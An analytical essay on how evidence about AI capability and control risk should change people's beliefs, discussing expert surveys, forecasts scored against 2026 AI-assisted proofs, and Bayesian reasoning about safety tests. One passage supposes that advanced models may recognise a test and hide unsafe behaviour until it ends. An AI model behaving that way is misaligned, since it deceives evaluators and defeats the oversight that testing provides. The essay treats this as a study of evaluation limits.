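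Anthropic's staff may know more, because they work with AI all day and some of them see models before the public does. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap in expectations mainly to these differences in experience. But the staff's work may suit AI unusually well, in which case their experience would be accurate but a poor guide to jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

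Knowing more about AI does not always raise expectations. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had doubled it in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff remembered earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are.

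A company could find out which explanation matters most by surveying people when they apply, when they start and a year later. Selection would produce a gap on the first day. If opinions shifted during the year, comparing employees who used unreleased models with those who only heard about them would help separate the effect of information from that of social influence. Anthropic surveyed each person only once, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

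### Forecasts that events can check

New evidence for or against claims about AI capability now appears almost every month. Field's survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. In the survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. One participant wrote that the language models of the time lacked the reasoning abilities needed to produce new knowledge.

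Language models have since acquired those abilities, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. Neither result amounts to AGI as the survey defines it, because mathematics is only one part of research and one in which computers can check the answers. But these results are much less surprising to people who expected AGI soon than to people who thought it too remote to worry about, so they should have made the sceptics less confident.

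Forecasts with numbers are easier to compare. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at 40% and another at 10%. Since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first forecaster's view of AI progress by 4 to 1. A person who always predicts rapid change can do well on a single question, so a fair comparison would also include questions on which progress was slow.

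Broad scenarios are harder to score. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant without transforming society. A commenter argues that the summary misreports the experts' answers. Even if the figures are right, the advances in mathematics are direct evidence only for the faster research in the rapid scenario. That scenario also includes prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer.

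Evidence about capability can also run short when models reach the top scores on the available tests. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and therefore posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They presumably knew the model well, but they worked for the same company and probably learned much of what they knew about the model from the same sources. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 16 outsiders who had each tested the model separately.

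### Evidence about losing control

The dispute about control depends much less on present facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests with opposing views on extinction differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

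Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not seem to explain such disagreements well. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months, but their views barely converged.

Researchers can't settle how dangerous advanced AI is by releasing a dangerous system to see what happens. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety researchers must show that something will never happen, and advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then favours safety by about 5 to 1. But if the dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would favour safety by only 1.1 to 1.

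Someone who thinks danger and safety equally likely should lower their credence in danger from 0.5 to 0.48 if this second system passes, and raise it to 0.91 if it fails. Before the test, these two credences must average exactly 0.5 when weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would make a person more worried, a pass must make them at least slightly less worried. Navaie writes that a pass may be evidence of deception. A pass can make hidden danger more likely relative to open danger, but it cannot make danger as a whole more likely if a failure would do so too. If someone became more worried after either result, testing could not correct their belief.

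People who expect no catastrophe can make the opposite mistake. They may count each year in which AI stays under control as evidence for their view, as the farmer counted each dry year as evidence that his rite prevented floods. The fear is mostly about systems more capable than any that exist, and the good behaviour of weaker systems is little evidence of how those would behave.

Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, which suggests that the researchers were more willing to admit uncertainty than to find someone to resolve it, or that nobody had offered to check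 their work.

Evidence about AI capability can still change how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. In 2023 Sempere gave a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe could come only from such systems, these numbers imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once the systems are feasible. Someone with the same numbers who became certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070 should raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25%. An advance in mathematics would justify going above 25% only if it also revealed something about whether people could control the systems.

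### What a social explanation proves

Even if safety researchers, sceptics and company staff all rely too much on their friends, as critics in this debate charge, that would not show that any of them is wrong. Some of them must be right about some things, since they contradict one another. An outsider could have accurately described the deep learning researchers who founded their own conference in 2013 as a small group who mostly talked to each other, but their methods went on to dominate the field.

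The earlier measure of evidence shows how much such a description can change a credence. An outsider might give a claim about AI a credence of 0.1 and then learn that ten experts believe it. If the outsider treats their opinions as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the credence rises to 0.87. If the outsider then discovers that nine of the experts adopted the first one's opinion, the ten opinions count as one and the credence falls to 0.14. It stays above 0.1 because the discovery removes most of the evidence for the claim without adding any evidence against it.

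The outsider's credence can fall below 0.1 if their starting opinion also came from these experts, perhaps through newspapers that quoted them. It can also fall if a true claim of this kind should have convinced people outside the group by now. For example, if a company says that its model can write working software, and after a year only its employees believe it, the lack of outside agreement is evidence against the claim. This argument is much weaker for claims about losing control of future systems, because neither insiders nor outsiders have had a chance to see whether those claims are true.

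An expert's agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the expert would have said something else had the evidence been different. A safety researcher who publicly became less worried after a good test result, or a sceptic who raised their estimates after the proofs of 2026, has shown some sign of responding to evidence. If an expert would have made the same forecasts whatever the models did, those forecasts give a listener no evidence, however many colleagues agree.
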